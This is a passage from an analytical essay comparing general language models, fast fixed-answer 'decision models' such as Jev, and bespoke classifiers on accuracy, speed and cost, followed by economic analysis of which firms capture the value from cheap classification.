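The medical case looks similar, but the general model needed more help. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored about 82% with a plain prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised this to 90.2% without changing the model:

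1. For each exam question, a program searched about 10,000 labelled training questions for the five most similar ones and put them into the prompt.
2. Each of these examples came with a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 had written beforehand.
3. GPT-4 answered the question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program took the most common answer.

GPT-4 used a large labelled collection to beat the specialist, so this was not a zero-shot win. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4. General models have since improved enough to do without the labels on this exam. GPT-5 scored about 96% in 2025 with no worked examples.

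*Actionable Interpretability for Churn Classification* (Sauter, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports the test on telecom call transcripts that Weisser and Lukassen cite, which compares zero-shot GPT-4 with the provider's bespoke classifier in daily use. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.95 against the classifier's 0.91, but the test set had only 28 churn cases, so the difference could come down to two mistakes. A model that finds 27 of the 28 cases and raises two false alarms has an F1 of 0.95, while one that finds 26 and raises three has an F1 of 0.91.

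GPT-4 was at least close to the production classifier, and it needed no training labels. Price would hardly be an obstacle to the provider switching. A ten-minute call is roughly 2,000 tokens, which cost 0.4 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price. Ten minutes of an employee's time cost almost 7 dollars at 40 dollars an hour.

### Decision services in place of language models

AI coding agents run commands on a computer, and some commands could delete files or leak passwords. Vercel, which hosts web applications, replaced GPT-6 Luna with Jev for classifying harmful commands. The agent has to wait for each check, so speed matters. At the median response times in the churn test, checking 100 commands one after another would take 151 seconds with Luna and 26 seconds with Jev.

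Vercel also sells access to Jev. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* (2026) cites TypeSafe's own evaluations, in which Jev was up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than language models. Jev's lead over Luna in the churn test was far smaller. At 194 times Jev's 0.26 seconds, a language model would take about 50 seconds to answer, so TypeSafe's speed figure probably comes from a model that reasons at length.

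Jev also had a slightly higher F1 on churn, but Weisser and Lukassen found no significant difference in accuracy between Jev and any of the closed language models. Harmful commands may be harder to judge than an eight-word message, and Luna beat every decision model on the broader *SO-Arena* tests. False alarms also matter, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones, it stops about ten harmless commands for every harmful one.

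Speak, which makes a language-learning app, used OpenAI's Decisions API to cut a delay from 1.4 to 0.13 seconds. That is about an elevenfold gain, in line with the "up to 10x faster" in OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). Weisser and Lukassen measured a smaller gain, from 1.51 seconds for GPT-6 Luna to 0.39 for its decision version, but their times include the trip through OpenRouter's gateway. If that trip adds 0.25 seconds to every request, it would raise 0.13 seconds to 0.38 but make little difference to a request that already takes 1.4.

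OpenAI's service still runs on a general model. According to 智东西's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's team saw the demand for Jev and decided to speed up GPT-6 Luna instead of training a new model. Nikunj Handa, who leads OpenAI's API products, said that OpenAI might later train a model specifically for such decisions. A decision model can only choose among the allowed answers, but it can handle many kinds of task, so the same service can screen commands and sort invoices without labelled examples of either. Speak's switch is therefore not evidence on whether a bespoke classifier could replace a language model.

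The narrower output may reduce accuracy slightly, since Luna's decision version scored a little lower than Luna on churn, though the gap could be due to chance. The two versions cost almost the same, so a company that switches to the decision version gains speed but saves almost no money.

Two companies describe their use of the API in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Datadog, which sells monitoring software, scores the risk of commands that AI agents write. Box, which stores companies' documents, chose the next processing step for 30 insurance certificates about five times faster than with OpenAI's ordinary interface, at the same accuracy. Thirty cases are too few to establish equal accuracy, because even if the API got them all right, its true error rate could be as high as 10%.

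A decision model can also save time by keeping work away from a slower system. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) describes a test in which a decision model chose among three tools (fetch, retrieve and ask) before any of them ran. The median answer took 5.6 seconds, compared with 22.3 seconds when every question went to "ask". A decision takes well under a second, so nearly all of the saving came from avoiding the slow tool. Routing was faster on 12 of the 13 questions. This is unlikely to be luck, since if each approach were equally likely to be faster, routing would win at least 12 times only about once in 600 tries. But 13 questions are too few to show how often the decision model picks a tool that gives a worse answer.

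### How far to trust company reports

Companies mostly publish their successes, and this alone can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose 100 companies each test a new model against their old one on 200 messages, and both models are 90% accurate at every company. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the measured difference will typically be about 3 points in either direction. If only the ten companies with the largest measured gains publish, the average published gain will be about 5 points.

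A before-and-after figure also has no control. When a team changes its model, it often shortens the prompt, drops the reasoning step or moves to a closer server in the same week, and each of these cuts the delay. To separate the effects, the team would have to send the same messages and instructions to both models, as Weisser and Lukassen did.

The companies that report these cases have something to sell. OpenAI chose the customers in its announcement, Vercel earns money when its customers use Jev, and Microsoft has a decision model of its own. Their speed figures are easier to believe than their accuracy figures, because anyone with an account can measure speed in a few minutes, while checking accuracy requires private data.

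### Small models built for one job

*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), published by O'Reilly in August 2026, argues for specialised models. It begins with chess, where ChatGPT breaks the rules within a few moves and Stockfish, a program that runs on an ordinary computer, beats any human. Chess suits a specialised model unusually well because its rules don't change and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

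The article's recent examples are closer to office work. Docling, a family of models whose smallest member has 258 million parameters, extracts text from PDF files so that a company doesn't have to send 100-page documents to an expensive language model. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks. None of these tasks is classification. Visa's search for a rare class of payment is a better example of that.

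Rosenblat also reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla favours using the largest general model early in a company's life, while the team is still working out what the problem is. The developers of the home-care software that Wang describes also started with a general model, and trained their small model only once the prompt was stable.

Some companies plan for specialized models before there is evidence that they do better. Calix, which makes broadband technology, has released an open-weight model for communications work and plans narrower ones for 2027. In *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), Calix's chief product officer, Shane Eleniak, argues that many network faults depend on data from one place, such as a customer's router, and that a small model can run close to that data. That is a good reason to want a small model, but Eleniak gives no measured comparison with a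 general one.

### A model that reads the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two kinds because OpenAI trained it further to decide whether content breaks a platform's rules, but not for any particular policy. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as two open-weight models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The platform sends its written policy with each post, and the model reasons about the post using that policy, then gives a verdict and an explanation. To change the rules, the platform edits the policy.

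This training helped in OpenAI's own test, which gave a model several policies at once. A text counted as a success only if the model judged it correctly under all of them, which kept every score below half. The larger safeguard model succeeded on 46% of the texts, the general model it came from on 33%, and GPT-5 on 43%.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model it introduces, and recommends them for complex risks where accuracy matters most. It also says that the model's reasoning takes too much time and computing to run on everything a platform publishes. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that deserves a closer look.

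The labels for such a classifier are expensive to replace. At the earlier estimate of 400 dollars per 1,000 short texts, 30,000 labels cost 12,000 dollars. If a rule change affects a quarter of them and staff can tell which, relabelling costs another 3,000 dollars for each change. With a model that follows a written policy, staff can edit the policy in an afternoon. The later decision models also work this way and answer much faster, but Šuppa and Kopčan found that a written rule recovers only a small part of what a model learns from labelled examples.

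### Conditions that favour each kind

The specialised models that lost to general models in 2023 had specialised in financial and medical knowledge. Such facts appear in public text, so the next general model learned many of them too. A bespoke classifier specialises in one organisation's labelling rule, which a larger general model cannot learn unless someone writes it down. Visa has little reason to expect general models to learn its transaction history, whereas Bloomberg could expect them to catch up on financial vocabulary.

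Stable categories and high volume together favour a bespoke classifier, because it has to repay its cost before the classification rule changes. The rule therefore has to last at least as many months as the break-even number of messages divided by the number received each month.

The 5,000-dollar classifier from the cost calculations breaks even after about 5 million messages if it makes two fewer mistakes per 100 messages and each mistake costs 5 cents. That takes five months at a million messages a month, and about 42 years at 10,000 a month. If the rule changes every three months and each change requires a new classifier, a company needs more than about 1.7 million messages a month to come out ahead. If each mistake costs a dollar, that threshold falls to about 83,000.

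When responses must be fast, restricting the model's output is usually a better first step than building a bespoke model. Speak and Box reduced their delays by switching to a decision service, without labelling any data. Only a system that cannot wait for any hosted service to respond needs a small model on its own machine.

General models have the advantage on rare categories when examples are scarce in absolute numbers. Fraud is a very small share of Visa's payments, but Visa processes billions of them, so it has enough fraudulent ones to train a classifier. Most companies have far fewer examples, and sometimes nobody has thought of the category yet. Mills reports that an AI agent from the analytics company Conviva reviewed more than 75,000 customer service chats from one week at an online shop and found that staff sometimes refunded more than the customer had already agreed to accept.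 The shop had no labels for this. Conviva estimates that there are over 10,000 overpaid refunds a year, or about one chat in 400, so staff would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen chats to collect 15 examples for a bespoke classifier.

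## Economic theory of who captures the value

When a classifier saves staff time or keeps customers from leaving, several parties can claim part of the gain. In theory, the company that uses the labels keeps most of the gain on ordinary tasks, because many sellers offer similar models and a large buyer can build its own. A supplier earns more when it controls something that rivals can't easily copy or buy.

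| Possible winner | Example | Source of its income |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Tokens, and contracts that cover many tasks at once |
| Makers of decision models | TypeSafe, Liquid AI | A low price on a very large number of decisions |
| Owners of labelled data | Visa | Fewer mistakes than competitors make |
| Hosting and chip suppliers | Google Cloud, Nvidia | Machine time and processors |
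| Gateways | OpenRouter, Vercel | Access to many vendors through one account |
| Firms that use the labels | The telecom company with the chatbot | Lower costs and customers who stay |

### The most a buyer will pay

A company that expects to make N decisions can rent a model at a price of p per decision. It can also build a classifier for a fixed cost F and run it for c per decision. If both are equally accurate, renting makes sense only while N × p is no higher than F + N × c. Dividing by N gives the highest price the company will accept:

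p_max = c + F/N

This ceiling is the break-even formula solved for price instead of volume. With a fixed cost of 5,000 dollars, 10 million decisions and a running cost near zero, the ceiling is 0.05 cents per decision, or 50 cents per 1,000. A seller without rivals could collect almost 5,000 dollars. If competition lowers the price to 2 cents per 1,000, the buyer pays 200 dollars and keeps the other 4,800. In the churn test, Jev cost about 2 cents per 1,000 decisions, and d1.2-ultra cost half as much.

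When the two models differ in accuracy, the most a buyer will pay for the rented model changes by (e_b − e_z) × L, where e_b and e_z are the error rates of the bespoke and rented models and L is the loss per mistake. If the rented model makes two fewer mistakes per 100 decisions and each mistake costs 5 cents, this ceiling rises by $1, to $1.50 per 1,000 decisions. On banking requests, where fine-tuned DeBERTa was 13 points more accurate than Jev, the same loss per mistake lowers the ceiling to −$6 per 1,000, so a bank with that volume should build its own classifier even if Jev is free.

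### Large buyers and small buyers

The ceiling falls as volume grows. The table again assumes a fixed cost of 5,000 dollars, equal accuracy and no running cost, and uses the prices from the churn test.

| Decisions | Price ceiling per 1,000 | Bill with GPT-6.2 Sol | Bill with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 | $68 | $2 |
| 10 million | $0.50 | $6,840 | $190 |
| 100 million | $0.05 | $68,400 | $1,900 |
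| 1 billion | $0.005 | $684,000 | $19,000 |

A threat to build a classifier is credible only if the buyer would gain by carrying it out. A company with 100 million decisions would save more than $63,000 by replacing GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI would have to cut its price or lose the business. A company with 100,000 decisions would have to spend $5,000 to avoid a bill of $68, so no vendor would take its threat seriously.

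Small buyers depend on competition between sellers. When two vendors offer equally good models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls to the running cost of the higher-cost vendor. If the two running costs are 0.5 and 0.8 cents per 1,000 decisions, the price settles near 0.8 cents and the lower-cost vendor earns about 3 dollars per million decisions above its running cost. Small customers also get this price if the vendors publish one list price for everyone.

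A vendor without rivals that charges everyone the same price might have to choose between selling to large companies and earning more from small ones. For example, its market might consist of ten companies with a million decisions each and one with 100 million. At just under 5 dollars per 1,000 decisions, the ten small companies would buy, paying almost 50,000 dollars in total, and the large one would build its own classifier. To keep the large one as well, the vendor would have to cut the price to just under 5 cents, which would reduce its revenue to about 5,500 dollars.

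Charging each customer 4,900 dollars for access, plus the running cost of each decision, would earn the vendor more than either price. All eleven companies would accept, because building their own classifier costs 5,000 dollars, and the vendor would collect 53,900 dollars in access fees. The vendor would need a product to attach the fee to, such as a model fine-tuned for the customer. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses token use, fine-tuning and pricing together. The vendor could not keep charging the fee if a rival offered the same service without one.

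Vendors keep some pricing power even when they have rivals, because switching costs customers money. If a developer paid 80 dollars an hour needs ten hours to test a new model and reset the thresholds, a vendor can charge an existing customer up to 800 dollars more than its cheapest rival before switching saves the customer money. Over 10 million decisions, that is 8 cents per 1,000, four times the 2-cent price. A gateway removes the work of connecting to a new vendor, but the developer still has to test the new model.

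Vendors can also earn more by selling more tokens per decision. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning. The user then accepts the default, chooses another amount or leaves. The paper proves that the default changes the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of not choosing. Otherwise, users who stay pick the amount that is best for them. A small company that never opens the settings may therefore pay for reasoning that its classification task doesn't need.

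### Inventions that are easy to copy

In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why innovators often earn little while customers, imitators and other firms benefit. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of x-rays. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

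In Teece's theory, three things decide who profits:

- The first is how well patents, secrecy or the nature of the technology protect it. Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems.
- The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Before that, companies compete with different designs. Afterwards, they compete mainly on price.
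- The third is who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a product needs in order to sell, such as factories, distribution and repair shops. Generic assets, like the equipment for making running shoes, are easy to hire. Specialised assets are tied to the invention, so their owners can claim part of the profit.

Decision models are poorly protected from imitation. TypeSafe keeps Jev's architecture secret, but about 17 vendors sold something similar within two months, and Li and Wagle got the same kind of answer from an open-weight language model without further training. The industry also quickly settled on a design in which the model takes a text and a fixed-choice question and returns a probability for each answer. Three of the leading vendors in the churn test had the same list price, 4.2 cents per million input tokens. Teece's theory predicts that in such a market the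 profit goes to whoever owns scarce complementary assets. For classifiers, these could be labelled data, access to customers or the software that acts on the label.

Secrecy works better in some industries, such as petrochemicals, where licensees of many processes depend on the inventor for a catalyst whose structure they can't work out by analysing it. Customers of a hosted model likewise never receive its parameters, and the vendor can cut them off, but a rival can compete with Jev without its parameters. The rival only needs a model that gives equally good answers, and it can start from an open-weight one.

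*Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) extends the theory to technologies with many uses, including artificial intelligence, and argues that their pioneers typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. Where the software is open source, a company needs high-quality data and a distinct product to profit from it. Teece also expected the best ways to make money from machine learning to be specific to each firm, because an algorithm learns faster when its focus is narrow. That reasoning predates general models that can follow a written labelling rule, and it still fits Visa's rare payments but not the churn messages.

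Imitators do not always win. Intel invented the microprocessor and, as Teece notes, still had a leading position more than 30 years later.

### How a general provider and a specialist divide the revenue

In Teece's theory, the outcome depends on who holds which asset. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, use game theory to work out how two companies that need each other divide the revenue. A generalist, G, builds a general model, and a domain specialist, D, adapts it to one field. The game has three steps:

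1. G and D agree on G's share of the revenue, δ. D gets the rest.
2. G invests in the general model, which brings it to a certain level of performance.
3. D decides how much further to improve it, and the final performance determines the revenue.

In one illustration, G brings the model to a performance of 21 and D raises it to 25. G gets 80% of the revenue, which is 20, and D gets the remaining 5.

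Each player invests only as long as its own share of the extra revenue covers the extra cost, so a larger share for G makes G invest more and D invest less. In this invented example, as in the case Laufer and colleagues solve in detail, doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. Amounts are in millions of dollars. G pays a²/12 for performance a, D pays b²/24 to improve it by b, and the revenue is a + b. The best choices are then a = 6δ for G and b = 12(1 − δ) for D, where δ is G's share of the revenue.

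| G's share | G builds | D adds | Revenue | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 67% | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 33% | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3.00 | 4 |

A generalist with all the bargaining power would take two thirds of the revenue here, because a larger share would lower both sides' profits. Below two thirds, one side can gain only at the other's expense. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for such cases, picks the share that maximizes the product of the two profits, giving the generalist about 38% of the revenue.

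Laufer and colleagues find that most of these bargaining rules lead to sharing even when one side's costs are far higher than the other's, because the specialist can walk away. They compare this to Apple letting outside developers sell iPhone apps and taking part of the revenue. But if improving the model costs D at least as much as building it costs G, a G with all the bargaining power would keep everything.

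When there are many specialists, each falls into one of three groups. Contributors invest in the model before they sell or use it, like a bank that fine-tunes the model on its own labelled requests. Free-riders use the model as it is, like a telecom company that only writes a prompt for Jev. Abstainers don't adopt it.

Two assumptions in the basic game favour the generalist. The first is that both sides get nothing without a deal, whereas a real specialist can often download an open-weight model. If D could earn 3 million dollars that way, it would refuse any deal that gives G more than half, which raises D's profit from 2 million to 3 million dollars and lowers G's from 4 million to 3.75 million. The second is that the two sides agree on the split before G spends anything. A decision-model vendor has usually trained its model before it meets a customer, so any price above the running cost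 is better than no sale.

### The case for the general provider

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that because general models are expensive to train but cheap to use, their average cost falls as usage grows. They cite an estimate of over 100 million dollars for training GPT-4. A training cost of 100 million dollars comes to 10 cents per decision over a billion decisions, and a hundredth of a cent over a trillion. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

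Even a hundredth of a cent per decision is 10 cents per 1,000 decisions, about eleven times the price of d1.2-ultra. A company could hardly recover the cost of training a frontier model by selling classification. But a general provider doesn't have to, because the same model also writes code and answers questions. OpenAI, for example, built its decision service by speeding up its existing model GPT-6 Luna.

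Bundling strengthens this advantage. Customers who buy several services from one company don't have to search for separate suppliers. If a company already pays OpenAI 10,000 dollars a month for other work, OpenAI could add 10 million classification decisions for free. These would cost OpenAI 100 dollars to run, at 1 cent per 1,000. A vendor that sells only decisions has no other income to cover that cost. Vipra and Korinek worry that dominant model makers could use methods like these to take over markets for products built on their models.

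The same paper contains the main arguments against this outcome. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier, and recognising a cancellation in a short message doesn't require a frontier model. They also note that companies further down the chain are hard to replace because they hold the data for their own tasks. The frontier had not become a monopoly by November 2026, when *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) described a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

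### The case for the specialist

A specialist can keep its lead if its advantage rests on knowledge that general models can't obtain. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, describe how Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Fireworks AI to fine-tune the low-cost Chinese model Kimi 2.6. The model's results improved by about 40% and matched those of frontier models at an eleventh of the cost. But a few days before the two companies published their results, Anthropic had released a new Opus model that set new records on the same tests.

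The investment company Bridgewater started with written instructions from its experts, but accuracy stalled below 80% because instructions capture only what an expert can put into words. It then worked with the AI lab Thinking Machines to fine-tune an open Qwen model on how its investors solve each problem. The fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy and made about 30% fewer errors than frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost.

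Harvey relied mostly on legal skills that the next general model could also learn, while Bridgewater used judgements that exist only inside the company. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor still consider it an open question whether Bridgewater's lead will last, because newer general models have overtaken specialised ones before. Large AI companies also hire professionals to add this kind of expertise to their training data.

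Bridgewater may not keep the whole gain. Firms that build and maintain custom models for others could charge for that work, and Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor expect them to be among the winners if the approach spreads. Employees also have a claim, because they might refuse to help if they suspect the company will take their knowledge and then dismiss them.

A specialist also needs the right to use the data it handles. A software supplier that processes a bank's requests may see millions of labelled examples, but if the contract reserves them for the bank, the bank has the stronger bargaining position.

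### The case for the user

If anyone can copy a product, competition passes the gain to its buyers. In the example with 10 million decisions, the vendors and hosts together receive 200 dollars, and the company that uses the labels keeps 4,800 dollars. Users of a standard interface can also switch to another vendor with little effort, and open-weight models limit what any vendor can charge.

Users may then lose part of the gain to their own customers. If only one telecom company can spot likely cancellations early, it keeps subscribers it would otherwise have lost. Once every operator uses the same cheap model, they all make offers to the same wavering subscribers, and much of the benefit goes to subscribers as lower bills. A company keeps its advantage only if it does something with the labels that its competitors can't, such as fixing the fault that made the customer angry.

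Low prices could also be temporary, because a vendor that sells below cost to drive out rivals could raise its price later. But the increase would be limited, because large customers could build their own classifiers and new vendors could start from open-weight models.

### Whether cheaper AI raises profits or only usage

*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price companies paid for tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, according to Ramp, a supplier of corporate payment cards. Optimists reply with the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient use of coal would increase the amount burned. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, argues in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating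 more work, so their total spending rises.

Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly usage responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of k and ε is constant, usage grows by a factor of k^ε and revenue changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). For a tenfold price cut, the results are:

| Elasticity | Usage | Suppliers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 68% lower |
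| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for tokens differ widely. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) puts it at 4.3 for Ramp's customers and 6.8 on OpenRouter. These figures seem too high. Ramp's customers used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much, so their average price fell by 58%, not the 43% Tunguz gives. With a 58% fall, the elasticity would be about 2.8. Even that figure includes growth that had other causes, such as better models and the spread of agents.

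*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites a more careful estimate by the economists Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, who used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. They found short-run elasticities just above one, at which a price cut leaves suppliers' revenue almost unchanged. OpenRouter's recent figures are consistent with this. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the elasticity there dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed.

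Dubach gives the example of a bank with a $2 million budget for reviewing contracts with AI. If the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million, because nobody gets a bigger budget by showing that the product has become cheaper.

Demand for classification may be even less responsive to price, because customers decide how many messages a chatbot receives. A company with a million messages a month that switches from GPT-6.2 Sol to Jev cuts its bill from 684 dollars to 19. Suppliers would recover the old revenue only if the company classified 36 times as many texts. It won't receive 36 times as many messages, but it could ask more questions about each one or check every step an AI agent takes. Dubach mentions a theoretical argument that agents, which may call a model hundreds of times per task, could make demand grow faster than prices fall.

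According to research that Dubach cites, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Sorting messages requires a fixed level of ability, so its price should fall too. Tunguz compares this outcome to light bulbs, whose makers sold vastly more while their revenue stayed flat as a share of the economy. Anthropic is the counterexample, with revenue that grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 made tasks cheaper, although that model was also better than its predecessor.

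Suppliers' profits can fall even as their revenue rises if their costs don't fall as fast as their prices. A vendor that charges 10 cents and pays 6 cents for computing earns 4 cents. If the price drops to 5 cents and the computing cost to 4, it earns 1 cent and must sell twice as much to keep the same revenue but four times as much to keep the same profit. Tunguz reports that rents for graphics processors at specialised cloud companies rose 48% in a year, and that the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 30% to 50% when customers renewed.

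For now, the owners of processors are gaining from the growth in usage. Processors are what Teece calls a generic asset, because the same machine can run any vendor's model, so their owners can charge high rents only while processors are scarce. Mills summarises a similar argument by Gabriel Snyder of Newsweek, that demand keeps growing while the profit moves to other companies in the chain. Buyers are also becoming more careful. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

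## Usage, prices and funding: who is being paid

In October 2026, the month after Jev's launch, decision models handled about a quarter of the requests on one large gateway but accounted for about half a percent of the spending. Buyers have probably kept most of the gain from cheap classification so far. The makers of closed language models still collect most of what companies spend on the gateways, largely for other kinds of work. TypeSafe has raised far more from investors than it can have earned from customers.

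### Two months of launches

TypeSafe began selling Jev on 15 September at 4.2 cents per million input tokens, with free output. Almeida said existing language models cost 20 cents to 10 dollars per million input tokens and about five times as much for output. Jev's input price was about a fifth of the lowest of those prices. Free output costs TypeSafe little because a decision model writes no text.

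Within 24 hours of Jev's release, Vercel counted nearly 13% of the paying teams on its gateway as users. The GPT-5.6 models reached about half that share on their first day, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 2%. A single test request was probably enough to count, so the figure measures curiosity better than regular use. Vercel said the next test was whether adoption would last.

Rivals followed within weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for websites and software, offered the decision model Clef from 1 October. By 11 November, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had also entered the market. Microsoft built its model on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and charged the same price as TypeSafe. Open models that anyone can download were also catching up. Mammoth-1's makers say it scores higher than Jev on Artificial Analysis's Decision Index.

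The newcomers copied Jev's idea, and many also support its request format, so a developer can try another vendor without rewriting much code (Lorica, 2026, *What I've learned using decision models*).

Teece's theory fits this sequence well. EMI lost its lead in CAT scanners after about six years, whereas TypeSafe faced competition from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google after eight weeks.

The theory also predicts that sellers of similar products undercut each other until the price reaches the running cost. Perplexity set its price at zero, but Microsoft and Liquid AI only matched Jev's list price. Perhaps 4.2 cents is already close to the cost of computing, or perhaps a lower price would win few customers. A company with a million short messages a month pays Jev about 19 dollars. A rival at half the price would save it 9.50 dollars a month, so one hour of developer time spent on switching,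 at 80 dollars, would take more than eight months to recover. At these prices, vendors have more to gain from better accuracy, faster answers or a place in software the customer already uses.

### What TypeSafe raised and what it may earn

In September, The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* described talks about an investment of 1 billion dollars or more in TypeSafe AI. The company's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), dated 9 October, gives the final sum in a footnote as 870 million dollars, at a valuation of 7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sequoia Capital and the earlier investor DCVC took part. If the valuation includes the new money, as is usual, the founders, staff and earlier investors hold shares worth about 6.6 billion dollars on paper.

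TypeSafe has not published its revenue, but its own statements allow a rough estimate. *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, a Chinese report by 潘 that draws on Bloomberg and TechCrunch, puts Jev's traffic at several trillion tokens a day. At the list price, a trillion tokens bring in $42,000, so three trillion a day would bring in $126,000, or about $46 million a year. The $7.5 billion valuation would be more than 160 times that annual revenue. Discounts or free trials would lower the revenue.

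TypeSafe would have to process about 24 trillion tokens a day at the current price to earn 375 million dollars a year, a twentieth of its valuation. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that all models on that gateway together processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or about 36 trillion a day. TypeSafe's investors are therefore counting on enormous growth, more expensive products, or both. The company plans more models and features for large companies.

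The company also told reporters that it makes a profit after operating costs. It has just over 20 employees, so this is plausible if each request takes little computing. It is less clear whether "operating costs" include research and training the next model, which can cost far more than answering requests.

Some of the money goes to suppliers. When demand surged after the launch, TypeSafe relied on Modal Labs, a company that runs AI models for others. 潘 reports that Modal was discussing a funding round at a valuation of about 15 billion dollars, twice TypeSafe's. A host like Modal can earn money whichever model succeeds, although it competes with many other hosts.

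Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who joined TypeSafe's board, compares the company to Cursor, an AI programming tool that his firm had also invested in and that SpaceX bought in 2026 for 60 billion dollars. He thinks Cursor made it easier to write more software, and TypeSafe will help developers write better software for less. His argument is more about developers' habits than about the model, and those habits could be a scarce asset in Teece's sense. TypeSafe says a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev, which would support his argument if those companies relied on the model. But TypeSafe doesn't name them, and it might count a company where only one employee has tried Jev.

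### A quarter of the requests, half a percent of the money

Decision models accounted for 26% of all requests on Vercel's gateway and 0.53% of spending, according to its November 2026 index, which covers October traffic. The average request to other models therefore cost about 66 times as much as one to a decision model.

Much of the gap comes from request size. An AI agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter, the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens. At the 12 cents per million tokens that agents paid there in early November, such a request costs about one cent. Jev's churn decisions used about 450 tokens and cost about 0.002 cents each, roughly 1/540 as much.

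The October figures also allow a rough estimate of what buyers saved. Of every 100 dollars customers spent on the gateway, 53 cents went to decision models. If the price differences from the churn test apply, the same decisions would have cost about 92 cents with GPT-6 Luna and about 19 dollars with GPT-6.2 Sol. Buyers who would otherwise have used Luna saved 39 cents, and those who would have used Sol saved more than 18 dollars, or about 35 dollars for every dollar they paid.

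The higher estimate is too generous, because many of these requests would never have been sent at Sol's price. A developer who pays almost nothing per question can afford to check every step an agent takes. These extra requests are worth something to the buyer, but less than Sol's price. Even so, the split resembles the one in the economic examples, where competition leaves most of the gain with the company that uses the labels.

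Vercel's data also show $64 of spending on Anthropic for each dollar spent on Jev. The ratio probably describes only teams that used Jev. All decision models together, including Jev, received 0.53% of the gateway's spending in October, so if the ratio covered the whole gateway, Anthropic's share would have been at most 34%. That would be a large drop in three months. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 65% of July's spending on 30% of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of other companies' tokens.

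Most of Anthropic's income comes from uses other than classification. Customers pay high prices for tokens used to write code or carry out long tasks, which a decision model can't do. A company can therefore move all its classification from Claude to Jev and still spend nearly as much with Anthropic as before. This is consistent with Vipra and Korinek's view that general providers spread their costs over many uses. It doesn't support their fear of a natural monopoly, because several providers share the spending.

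### Open-weight models: most of the tokens, little of the revenue

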